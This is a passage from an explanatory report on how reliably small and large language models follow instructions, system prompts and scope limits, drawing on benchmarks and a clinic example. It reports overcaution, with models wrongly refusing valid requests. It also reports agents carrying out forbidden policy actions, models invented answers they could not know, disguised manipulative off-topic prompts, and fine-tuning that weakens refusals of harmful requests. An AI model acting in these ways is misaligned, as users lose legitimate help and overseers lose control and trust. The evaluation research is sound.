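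The general model in that comparison is the same size and from the same family as the one that ignored 80.74 per cent of the reversed instructions on RACE-Middle. But Delaunay's rule added an exception, marked as a mandatory override, while the other instruction reversed the whole task. A clinic may therefore find it easier to add "treat any message that mentions a fall as urgent" than to swap the meaning of two labels.

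Even large models applied the added rule too widely. When the code word was "velvet" and the note contained "velvetwood", models correctly ignored the rule only about 30 per cent of the time. A clinic with a special rule for Dr Wood's patients would need to check whether the model also applies it to Dr Woodward's.

### Consistency across wordings and repeats

A single score can hide the kind of sensitivity to wording that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model showed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten by adding nine variants. Three variants reworded the request, three added a compatible demand, and three changed a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The paper's measure, reliable@10, counts a group as passed only if the model passes all ten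 prompts.

All 46 models did worse on this measure. GPT-5, the best overall, fell from 95.9 per cent on the original prompts to 78.4 per cent on complete groups. The best open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, fell from 92.1 to 71.0. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest and weakest model, fell from 58.0 to 22.2. It lost about 62 per cent of its original score, while GPT-5 lost about 18 per cent.

If every variant were as hard as the original and failures occurred independently, GPT-5 would pass about 66 per cent of the groups (0.959¹⁰) and Qwen3-0.6B fewer than 1 per cent (0.58¹⁰). Both did better than that, so their failures must cluster in particular groups. A deployer can therefore test a small model to find out which kinds of request it handles dependably.

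Larger models generally scored higher, but training also mattered. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed 57.1 per cent of the groups, almost 14 points lower than its successor of the same size. Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on complete groups. A deployer who chose by IFEval score alone could therefore pass over a more consistent model.

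A small model can make up much of the difference if it gets several attempts. Dong and colleagues let Qwen3-4B produce three replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any reply complied. It scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did with one attempt. In practice, a program would have to identify the compliant reply, which is possible for a word limit or a rule that the assistant must ask for a date of birth, but much harder for a rule about giving medical opinions.

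A model can also fail when the wording stays exactly the same, because most deployed models choose their words partly at random. The benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench) measures this kind of inconsistency in agents. As *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, an agent serves a simulated customer through a company's software while keeping to a written policy, and the benchmark compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Its measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k repeated trials of the same task, averaged over the tasks:

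pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks

where pᵢ is the chance of success in one trial of task i.

Suppose two booking assistants each succeed 80 per cent of the time. Assistant A has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, while assistant B always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth. They get the same score in a single trial, but over four trials A's pass⁴ is only 41 per cent (0.8⁴), while B's remains 80 per cent. The clinic could have staff take over the one task that B gets wrong, but it would have to watch every booking that A handles.

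### Long rule lists and agent policies

A real system prompt usually contains many rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a list of forbidden words. A program checked every rule. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 93.8 per cent of its essays, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 91.9 per cent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 85.0 per cent. Two open Qwen models, with 35 and 27 billion parameters, did so in 72.5 and 58.8 per cent respectively.

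The differences between the models almost disappeared as the list of rules grew. With 40 rules, the best model followed all of them in 31.2 per cent of its essays and the worst in 9.4 per cent. With 80 rules, no model followed them all in more than 2 per cent of its essays.

The greater number of chances to fail explains only part of the drop. Sonnet's result with 10 rules corresponds to keeping each rule about 99.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, and with independent failures, about 60 per cent of its essays with 80 rules would have been perfect, but none were. Either the model kept each rule less often as the list grew, or the rules became harder to satisfy together. Either way, a deployer who put 80 rules into one prompt could not rely on a frontier model to follow them all.

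Eliav found no consistent advantage to putting rules in the system prompt rather than the user's message. With 160 rules, the share followed was 6.6 percentage points higher for Haiku and 8.7 points lower for Gemini when the rules were in the user's message. Sonnet showed no clear difference.

Agents have to follow rules about actions as well as text. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, covers customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task requires the agent to refuse a request that breaks the policy or make a permitted change correctly, and to tell the customer the right things. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses pass⁴ as its main measure and divides the 50 airline tasks into 24 that call for refusal and 26 that call for action, so an agent that refused everything would fail more than half of them.

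Small gaps between published τ²-bench scores may come from differences in test setup rather than in the models. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that scores fell by 3 to 5 points when the test software deleted all of a model's earlier reasoning, as the official version does, instead of keeping the reasoning since the user's last message. A comparison between a small model and a large one needs to use the same setting for both.

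Frontier models still make many policy errors. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a frontier agent with the full policy in its prompt carried out forbidden actions in 13 to 15 per cent of the episodes designed to provoke them. It also rejected about 9 per cent of legitimate requests. A clinic using such an assistant would have to deal with both unauthorised changes and patients wrongly turned away.

The vendor's training can matter more than the size of the model. *BMMS* (2026) tests models against the rules of behaviour that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their own models. Claude Haiku never broke any of Anthropic's strict rules, while the larger Claude Sonnet broke 9.1 per cent of them at least once. GPT-4o broke 70.7 per cent of OpenAI's strict rules at least once. OpenAI's rules are harder to follow, since all three models did worse on them. Even so, the Claude models broke OpenAI's strict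 rules in about 19 per cent of individual tests, and GPT-4o broke them 1.9 times as often. Some of this gap is due to GPT-4o's age, since a newer OpenAI model closed about half of it.

### Solving the problem but ignoring the constraints

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models also follow instructions better. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 maths problems, each with one to three added constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas.

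None of the 23 models did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every constraint in 50.71 per cent of cases. Within the Qwen3 family, adherence was 27.86 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 44.05 at 4 billion, 37.86 at 8 billion, 50.71 at 14 billion and 43.81 at 32 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model also followed constraints more often than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, which scored 41.43 per cent. It solved fewer problems than these larger models, except that under constraints it solved more than the Llama model (58.57 per cent against 54.05).

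Adherence was lower when the reasoning was longer. Because harder problems produce longer reasoning, this correlation alone does not show that length lowers adherence. Fu and colleagues therefore made a 1.5-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and its adherence fell steadily. They suggest that a constraint loses influence as more text comes between it and the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's adherence from 43.81 to 59.29 per cent, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.00 to 63.81 per cent.

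Reasoning can also help. In *Inverse IFEval*, the reasoning version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 49.21 per cent on the English questions. The version without reasoning scored 30.43 per cent, and a 235-billion-parameter model without reasoning scored 40.28 per cent. This may be because those questions require a model to detect that it should depart from its usual responses, and reasoning gives it a chance to do so. In MathIF, most of the reasoning goes towards solving the problem, and the constraint is secondary.

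The effect of reasoning also differs between vendors. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tests whether models that accept images follow their system prompts. Turning on reasoning improved the results of GPT-5.4 models in nearly every category but often worsened the results of Claude models. Deployers can usually turn reasoning on or off, so it is worth testing their actual rules with both settings.

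Some instructions apply to a model's reasoning. For example, a clinic that stores its assistant's reasoning might want patients' names kept out of it. Models seem especially unreliable at following such instructions. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open reasoning models with rules on the language, format and length of their reasoning, and no model complied more than 25 per cent of the time.

MathIF also gives some evidence that specialised training can make a model follow instructions less reliably. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to maths problems. The model's average score on maths benchmarks rose from 13.59 to 23.10 per cent, but the share of MathIF problems on which it followed every constraint fell from 15.95 to 7.86 per cent. A further stage of training, which rewarded correct answers, raised the maths score to 32.82 per cent but left adherence at 7.62 per cent.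 Reasoning models also scored lower than general assistants built from the same base models on IFEval, which is not confined to maths problems.

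## What narrow training does to instruction following

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found in *InstructReplay* that the loss Fu and colleagues saw after maths training can be much larger in other subjects. They taught three small general assistants (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) new facts, training each one once on engineering documents and once on biomedical articles. Each subject had 9,600 questions with short answers.

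After the biomedical training, SmolLM3-3B answered 37 per cent of questions about the new facts correctly, up from 16 per cent. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 71 to 9 per cent. Across all six combinations of model and subject, IFEval scores fell by an average of 44.9 points and by at least 33.3. Average scores on tests of maths, reasoning and coding fell by 28 to 36 points.

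The average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.4 points. The models did not have to write anything in this test, because the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options. On the reasoning test, software could not find an answer in 45 per cent of the tuned models' replies, up from 6 per cent. The contrast suggests that the models still knew most of what they had known before, but had changed how they replied. The share of correct answers among the readable replies also fell, from 76 to 64 per cent, so the form of the replies was not the whole problem. A clinic that tested its tuned assistant only on the new facts and on multiple-choice questions could miss the damage entirely.

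### How short answers can spread

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340. Shi and colleagues propose that the short answers taught the models to be terse in all their replies. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit this effect to biomedicine, because each example makes a short, direct answer more likely, the same weights handle every other kind of message, and no example shows a request that needs a longer reply.

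One IFEval prompt asks for a letter, entirely in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words without a capital. After the biomedical training, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This reply urges the friend to vote, but it is not a letter, and the capital P breaks the lowercase rule.

Short replies that miss a minimum word count account for little of the loss, since the tuned models' compliance with length rules fell by only 11 points. Their compliance with rules about how a reply must begin or end fell from 90 per cent before training to 13 per cent after it. At the clinic, such a rule might require every message to end with the emergency number.

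Shi and colleagues tuned 60 models by various methods and found that those whose replies shrank most tended to lose most on IFEval (a rank correlation of 0.77). This does not prove that shorter replies caused the losses, but a method called Self-Rewrite gives more direct evidence. Before training, the original model rewrites each training answer in its own words, which makes the answers longer and closer to its usual style. Training on the rewritten answers lowered IFEval scores by about 25 points on average, a little over half the loss with the original answers. Since rewriting changes both length and wording, this result does not show which matters more.

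### Replaying the model's own answers

The researchers' remedy makes the model rehearse its old behaviour while it learns the new facts. Before any training, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, divided equally among instruction following, academic tasks, maths, code and translation. The researchers save these answers and keep a frozen copy of the original model. Each training step then combines 32 of the new question-and-answer pairs with 32 of the saved answers, and adjusts the weights to lower a total of two losses:

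total loss = L_D + λ L_R

L_D is the cross-entropy loss on the new facts, averaged over the fragments of each answer. L_R measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy on the general instructions. At each point h in a saved answer, the software compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next fragment v:

drift at h = Σᵥ p₀(v | h) log [p₀(v | h) / p(v | h)]

Here p₀ is the frozen copy's probability and p is that of the model in training. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities differ more. L_R is the average divergence over the saved answers, and λ, which the researchers set at 0.25, sets the weight of L_R.

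Suppose the lowercase letter could start only with "dear" or "Please". The frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the model in training has drifted to 0.3 and 0.7. With natural logarithms, the drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. Reducing the drift moves probability back towards "dear". The penalty does not apply to the biomedical questions, so the model can still learn to answer those briefly.

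The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model followed every instruction.

| Model and subject | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | Fine-tuning with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, engineering | 70.8 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 67.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B, biomedicine | 70.8 | 9.2 | 39.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, engineering | 80.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, biomedicine | 80.8 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 80.0 |
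| Phi-4-mini, engineering | 68.3 | 23.3 | 54.2 | 67.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, biomedicine | 68.3 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 67.5 |

Replay cut the average decline across all five general tests from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as they did without it. Training took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model in biomedicine, not counting the time to generate the saved answers. LoRA also reduced the decline, but scores on the new facts rose by only 5.1 points on average, compared with 15.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

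The penalty's effect depends largely on which text it is applied to. When Shi and colleagues applied it to the short factual answers, IFEval scores still fell by 43.3 points, because training was changing those same answers. When they applied it to text the model had generated without any instruction, scores fell by 14.2 points. They also tried replaying the instruction dataset's original answers, which other people or models had written. Scores on the general tests then fell by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 3.1 when they replayed the model's own answers.

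Replay might still fail to protect a deployed assistant. The general instructions covered much the same skills as the tests, and the researchers did not check whether the models still refused harmful requests. They also put every test instruction in the user's message, so the scores do not measure how well a tuned model obeys a system prompt, where the clinic keeps its rules. All three models have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a larger one would forget less.

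### Different models, different data

Other studies of narrow training report smaller losses, and some report gains. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three assistants with about 7 billion parameters on each of four existing training sets for table work, such as answering questions about tables or checking claims against them. Mistral's IFEval score fell from 58.8 per cent to between 29.6 and 38.0, depending on the training set. Phi 3's rose from 60.7 per cent to between 63.3 and 70.1, while OLMo's stayed within about 3 points of its original 45.6.

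Mistral also lost instruction following but kept its general knowledge. Its MMLU score changed by less than 2 points with every training set. Deng and colleagues suggest that some models are inherently more robust, or that the table tasks resembled Phi's earlier training, but they tested neither explanation. Because tuned models might ignore an instruction to reply in JSON, a format that other programs can read, the researchers dropped format requirements from the question-answering tests and used another model to extract the answers. A clinic's booking software would not have this second model unless the clinic added one.

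But narrow training can also raise Mistral's scores. Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025), in *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, adapted the same version of Mistral to defence for a French research challenge. They trained it on about 80,000 examples of summarising, writing titles and answering questions. Its score rose from 48.4 to 55.5 per cent on the English version of IFEval and from 51.9 to 54.0 per cent on a French version. The French and table-tuning studies scored the benchmark differently, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.

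The variety of the training data may explain why the same model gained in one study and lost in the other, though neither study isolates its effect. Rousseau and colleagues varied the wording of the requests and paired them with 45 different system prompts to keep the model from depending on any one prompt. The French results also show that shorter replies need not mean worse instruction following. The adapted models wrote shorter replies than the original Mistral, and outside colleagues who compared them complained about the brevity, but the IFEval scores of the version discussed here had risen.

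The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, may also matter. Shi and colleagues used a rate twenty times that of the table study and five times that of the French instruction tuning, which might help to explain why all three of their models lost so much. The learning rate does not explain Mistral's results, because the French study used a higher rate than the table study and still reported a gain.

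Rousseau and colleagues got worse results when they first trained Mistral on the defence documents as plain text, a step called continued pre-training. Mistral's French IFEval score fell to between 41.3 and 43.8 per cent across three versions of this procedure. Adding 5,891 general instructions in French to the later training raised the score from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. A deployer who wants a model to absorb a large collection of documents therefore has good reason to include general instructions in the later training.

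A larger model may be better at following instructions to begin with, but these studies give little reason to think that size prevents forgetting. Deng and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Phi scored higher on IFEval than a 4-billion-parameter version both before and after training. Yet Mistral, which is about the same size as the larger Phi, lost more than 20 points. None of these studies fine-tuned a frontier model.

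Narrow training can also weaken performance on the task it is meant to teach. In *Exploring the Reasoning Depth of Small Language Models in Software Architecture*, Vo, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to write records of software design decisions. They used LoRA and made ten passes over only 76 examples. An AI judge compared each decision with an expert's and rated its technical quality from 0 to 100. Vo and colleagues call this rating "compliance", although it does not measure how well the models followed instructions.

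The rating fell for nine of the ten models, but by less than 0.3 points for two of them. Phi-3-mini's fell most, from 66.4 to 47.8. Most models' scores for textual similarity to the experts' decisions stayed about level or improved, so the tuned models may have learned to imitate the experts' wording without making equally good decisions. Adding two examples to the prompt, without training, raised Phi-3-mini's rating to 72.1 but lowered the ratings of six other models, so it is not a dependable substitute for training. The results for individual models are uncertain because the test set had only 19 cases and no human architect checked the judge's ratings.

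### Refusals and truthfulness after training

General assistants learn to refuse dangerous requests, and narrow training can weaken that behaviour too. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for healthcare, law and finance. The study used four training methods and two versions of the training data, one with misleading statements added. Three repeats of each combination made 216 runs. The study then tested each tuned model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers, and on 200 harmful requests.

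The effects of ordinary fine-tuning differed by model. Gemma's TruthfulQA score started at 0.53 and fell by 0.06 to 0.07 after training for healthcare or finance, but by less than 0.02 after training for law. Llama's score rose by about 0.02 after training for law or finance and fell by about as much after training for healthcare. The misleading statements in the training data made no consistent difference.

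Gemma failed to refuse 1.5 per cent of the harmful requests before training on the unaltered healthcare data and 11.8 per cent afterwards. Across Gemma and Llama, the two models with safety training, the failure rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. TinyLlama refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning, so a small general model may have no safety behaviour to lose.

In an earlier version of Paramkusham's paper, Llama appeared to comply with 70 per cent of the harmful requests after legal training. The scoring program had missed many refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model often used a curly one. With this corrected, the figure was 10.2 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent before the training. The corrected program still looks only for phrases of refusal, so it can count a useless or irrelevant reply as compliance.

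Paramkusham also tested three methods of preserving refusals, and none improved on ordinary fine-tuning for Gemma and Llama taken together. One trained the models to prefer better replies over worse ones, but according to the training logs, they learned almost nothing from it. Another merged in weights from separate safety training, which raised the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse by 1.3 percentage points and lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 0.04.

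The third method, safety replay, made refusals considerably less reliable. It added up to 5,000 replies from a public dataset of preferred assistant answers to the training data for each subject. On average, Gemma and Llama then failed to refuse 9.6 percentage points more of the requests than after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma on the unaltered healthcare data, the failure rate rose by 44.7 points, to more than half of the requests. Results also varied greatly between repeats. Three versions of Gemma trained for finance with different random seeds failed to refuse 2.0, 15.0 and 69.5 per cent of the requests.

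### Why replay helped in one study and hurt in the other

The contents of the replayed data probably explain part of the difference. The dataset Paramkusham used for safety consists mostly of helpful answers, with comparatively few refusals. When Gemma was trained on this dataset alone, with no healthcare, legal or financial data, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent. Gemma already refused almost all such requests, so training on mostly helpful answers could only make it refuse less often.

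The replay runs for law and finance used more than four times as much subject data as the ordinary runs, which makes those comparisons hard to interpret. For healthcare, both runs used the same 9,502 examples, yet Gemma's refusals worsened most there, so extra subject data cannot be the whole explanation.

Another possible reason is the source of the rehearsed answers, though neither study tested this on refusals. *InstructReplay* used the models' own earlier answers, while Paramkusham used answers from an outside dataset. If Gemma had first answered a set of harmful requests, nearly all its saved replies would have been refusals, and rehearsing them might have preserved its tendency to refuse.

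The evidence only partly supports this conjecture. The models in *InstructReplay* forgot more when they rehearsed the dataset's answers than when they rehearsed their own, but the dataset's answers still cut the average decline from 28.1 to 7.5 points. The general instructions that restored Mistral's French score also came from an outside dataset. Outside answers can therefore help a model keep following instructions, and the harm to Gemma's refusals probably depended on what the answers said as well as where they came from. The clinic could not assume that replaying general answers would protect its rules on refusal. It would need to include requests the assistant should decline, paired with refusals, and then test the result.

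### When lost generality is harmless

This forgetting does not matter for some jobs where the task never changes. Suppose the clinic trains a model only to sort incoming messages into six categories. The training examples cover every rule the model needs, constrained decoding limits its output to the six labels, and ordinary code handles the next step. The model never has to write a letter or follow a new instruction, so a lower IFEval score does not matter to the clinic. Mastercard's model for card transactions does a similarly fixed job.

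Narrow training can damage a model's general ability to follow instructions, which matters for an assistant that talks to patients and still takes some of its rules from a system prompt. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes its assistant on short, correct answers about opening hours and how to prepare for blood tests. The prompt still tells it to give the emergency number to anyone with chest pain, decline questions about medication and write in a warm tone. None of the training examples show the assistant following these rules, so the clinic is relying on a general ability that the fine-tuning may have weakened.

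The task has not changed, but the assistant may now leave out the emergency number. *InstructReplay* found some of the largest drops in compliance for rules about what a reply must contain. The assistant may also answer a medication question it would once have declined, or become so brief that patients find it curt. Its score on questions about opening hours could improve at the same time, so the clinic would not see these problems in that score.

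The clinic could reduce the risk by including examples of these rules in the training data, such as messages that call for the emergency number or a refusal. Marquardt and Brule's results show that fine-tuning can teach a style of reply, and the same training can include these examples. This works best for rules that seldom change. LoRA offers another safeguard because software can switch off the added weights. The clinic could use the tuned version for questions about opening hours and the original model for everything else, provided the software could reliably tell the two kinds of message apart.

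## Staying within the assigned job

To stay within its job, an assistant also has to tell one kind of message from another. The clinic's booking assistant has to recognise that a question about a blood thinner falls outside its rules, and decline it. The clinic could instead use a model that can output only one of six category labels. That model will never give advice about blood thinners, however the patient words the question.

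A weak model can look safe simply because it fails to act, and a test that counts only forbidden answers cannot distinguish this from good judgement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates the two for agents that operate a phone by measuring whether an agent produces a relevant action at a risky moment, and then how often that action is safe. Across eight models, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with producing a relevant action (0.906) but only weakly with choosing a safe one (0.239). Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary tasks (53.0 and 52.8 per cent), but when they did act, Claude chose safely 88.0 per cent of the time and MobileAgent 31.4 per cent. General ability is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will respect a limit.

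### Twenty-one assistants and their limits

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge requests when a system prompt gives them a job. It uses prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a travel booker and a medical scheduler. Each prompt gives the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, a sentence for declining everything else, and examples of good replies.

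Each assistant received three kinds of question. ChatGPT-5 wrote the valid ones, 50 per assistant in each language, and the researchers kept only those that all three human checkers judged to be within the job. The plainly off-topic ones were 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, on subjects such as astronomy and accounting. For the third kind, a Llama model rewrote each off-topic question to look like part of the assistant's work while still asking for the same fact. For example, it might turn a question for the bank assistant into a request to choose a transaction code. The model also added pressure not to refuse, so these disguised questions test resistance to manipulation as well as the ability to recognise a topic.

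The benchmark combines the results in one score:

score = 2AR / (A + R), where R = (R₁ + R₂) / 2

A is the percentage of valid questions that the model accepts, R₁ the percentage of plainly off-topic questions that it refuses, and R₂ the percentage of disguised ones that it refuses. The score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two values. An assistant that answered everything would have an A of 100 and an R of 0, so it would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

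The table shows a selection of the English results. The Qwen-3 models ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Valid, accepted (%) | Plainly off-topic, refused (%) | Disguised, refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
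| Qwen-3 8B | 87.52 | 98.96 | 45.95 | 79.28 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 98.48 | 59.57 | 9.10 | 50.92 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 81.62 | 18.53 | 0.95 | 17.40 |

The flagship commercial models did best and the smallest open model in the table did worst. Among the cheaper commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92 per cent of the plainly off-topic questions, while GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the valid ones.

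Size does not explain the order in between. Qwen-3 8B scored higher than the 235-billion-parameter model and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones (71.89 and 71.61). Some of this irregularity may come from mixing two releases. The 4-, 30- and 235-billion-parameter models belong to a later update, and their scores rise with size, from 50.92 to 65.10 to 77.77. The 8-billion-parameter model belongs to the original release, so its lead over the largest model reflects differences in training as well as size.

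Reasoning before answering raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Lei and colleagues conclude that it makes models easier to lead off topic, because the average Qwen-3 score was 44.17 with reasoning and 58.09 without. The five models that can switch reasoning on and off all did worse with it on, and the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 79.28 to 42.12. But the separate reasoning models that the developer released at 4 and 30 billion parameters scored 78.74 and 88.64, far above the versions without reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model also scored higher than the 235-billion-parameter model without reasoning. In these tests, how the developer trained a model to reason seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

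### What the score means for 10,000 messages

Most deployers would be worse off with Qwen-3 8B than with Qwen-3 235B, even though the smaller model scores slightly better. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages, 9,500 valid and 500 plainly off-topic, and each model behaves as it did in the test.

The 8-billion-parameter model accepts 87.52 per cent of valid requests, so it wrongly refuses about 1,186 patients (9,500 × 0.1248). The larger model wrongly refuses about 90 (9,500 × 0.0095). Both stop nearly all the off-topic messages, and answer only about 5 and 3 of them respectively. The smaller model therefore makes about 1,191 mistakes and the larger one about 94. (The paper's text puts the smaller model's acceptance rate above 95 per cent, but only the 87.52 in its table reproduces the published score.)

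The smaller model gets its higher score from the disguised questions. If all 500 off-topic messages were disguised, it would answer about 270 of them and the larger model about 357. With the smaller model, the clinic would then stop about 86 more disguised requests but turn away about 1,095 more patients with valid requests, or roughly 13 for every extra disguised request stopped. The smaller model would make fewer mistakes overall only if at least about 40 per cent of all messages were disguised.

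The benchmark's score differs so much from this result because it gives valid and off-topic questions equal weight, whatever their share of real traffic, and gives disguised questions half of the off-topic weight. That may suit a public chatbot that people constantly try to misuse. A deployer would do better to weight the three percentages by its own mix of messages. It should also consider how serious each mistake would be, since an opinion on a blood thinner could do far more harm than an answer about astronomy.

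The percentages would not carry over exactly to a clinic, because Lei and colleagues used multiple-choice form even for the valid questions, and patients do not write to a booking assistant that way. Some of the wrongful refusals may be caused by the exam-like format.

### Reminders, slips and newer models

In *OffTopicEval*, the wording of the system prompt strongly affected how often models refused questions. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.38 per cent of the plainly off-topic questions with only the first paragraph of each prompt, 84.64 per cent with six paragraphs, but only 70.69 per cent with all eight. For Mistral 24B, the full prompt raised refusals of disguised off-topic questions from 6.76 to 76.60 per cent, but lowered acceptance of valid questions from 90.57 to 71.73 per cent.

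A short reminder after the user's message sometimes did more. It told the model to go back to the system prompt and decide, yes or no, whether to respond. Llama-3.3 70B's score rose from 53.92 to 94.99, and the model still accepted 98.29 per cent of valid questions. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, refuse 43 per cent of valid questions, and its score fell from 79.90 to 71.44. Gemma-3 27B refused even more, accepting only 37.14 per cent. A clinic could try such a reminder in an afternoon, but it would have to check whether the model still accepted ordinary bookings.

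Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others, which a single-message test would miss. In a test with the human resources assistant, Lei and colleagues let each model answer a disguised off-topic question and then continued the conversation. Llama-3.3 70B refused 68.92 per cent of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 2.79 per cent after it had answered one. Its refusal rate for plainly off-topic questions fell from 99.60 to 52.99 per cent. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all the plainly off-topic questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.92 to 29.17 per cent.

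All the models in *OffTopicEval* date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones. Even two of the best, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, answered a coding question when the researchers disguised it further. In 2026, the frontier agent in *AgentPolicyForge* still carried out forbidden actions and turned away some legitimate requests.

A request can also be out of scope because the assistant lacks the information to answer it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) put agents in the middle of an office task and had a colleague ask them something they could not know, such as how long a piece of work would take. The right response is to admit this or ask someone. Qwen2.5 models invented an answer in 49.6 per cent of cases at 7 billion parameters, 40.7 at 32 billion and 37.1 at 72 billion. GPT-4o did so in 32.3 per cent. Larger Qwen models invented answers less often,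 but Llama-3.3 70B did no better than the smallest Qwen model. An AI judge scored the replies and agreed with human raters only about three-quarters of the time on a sample, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

### Training a model to stay on topic

None of the assistants in *OffTopicEval*'s main comparison had special training for their jobs, so its results are about general models of different sizes. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) compared prompted models with ones they had trained to stay on topic. They generated 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, banking and travel. Each conversation has its own system prompt, and they inserted messages meant to draw the assistant off topic. The correct reply to such a message is a fixed refusal sentence.

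The test used banking conversations, which were kept out of the training data. Two experts wrote 100 off-topic messages for 20 of these conversations. Their messages were harder than the generated ones because they followed more naturally from what came before. For instance, a question about beaches near the destination follows more naturally from a flight booking than a request for a good book does. About a fifth of the experts' messages broke a rule about tone, which has little to do with topic.

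The table gives each model's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, for declining these messages.

| Model | Prompted only | Trained to stay on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.278 | 0.885 |
| NVIDIA 43B | 0.179 | 0.870 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.675 | not tested |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model declined 81 per cent of the off-topic messages, while GPT-4-Turbo declined 52.5 per cent. The small model still answered 99.5 per cent of the on-topic messages, against 99.7 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo, so it was not refusing more of everything. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first raised its F1 to 0.72, but most of the gap between the two models remained.

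The small trained model clearly beat a frontier model of its time, and training accounts for the difference. The 43-billion-parameter model gained about as much from the same data and finished almost level with the small one, but the two models have different origins, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. It is unknown whether GPT-4-Turbo would have done even better with training.

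The scoring favoured the trained models to some extent. It checked for phrases from the fixed refusal and a few similar expressions, so a polite change of subject in other words could have counted as a failure. All the models were instructed to use the fixed refusal, but only the trained ones had been trained on it. The test is also small and confined to banking, and GPT-4-Turbo is far behind today's frontier models. In *OffTopicEval*, the flagship models of 2025 refused at least 95 per cent of plainly off-topic questions with only a prompt. A small trained model may therefore no longer have an advantage on easy cases.

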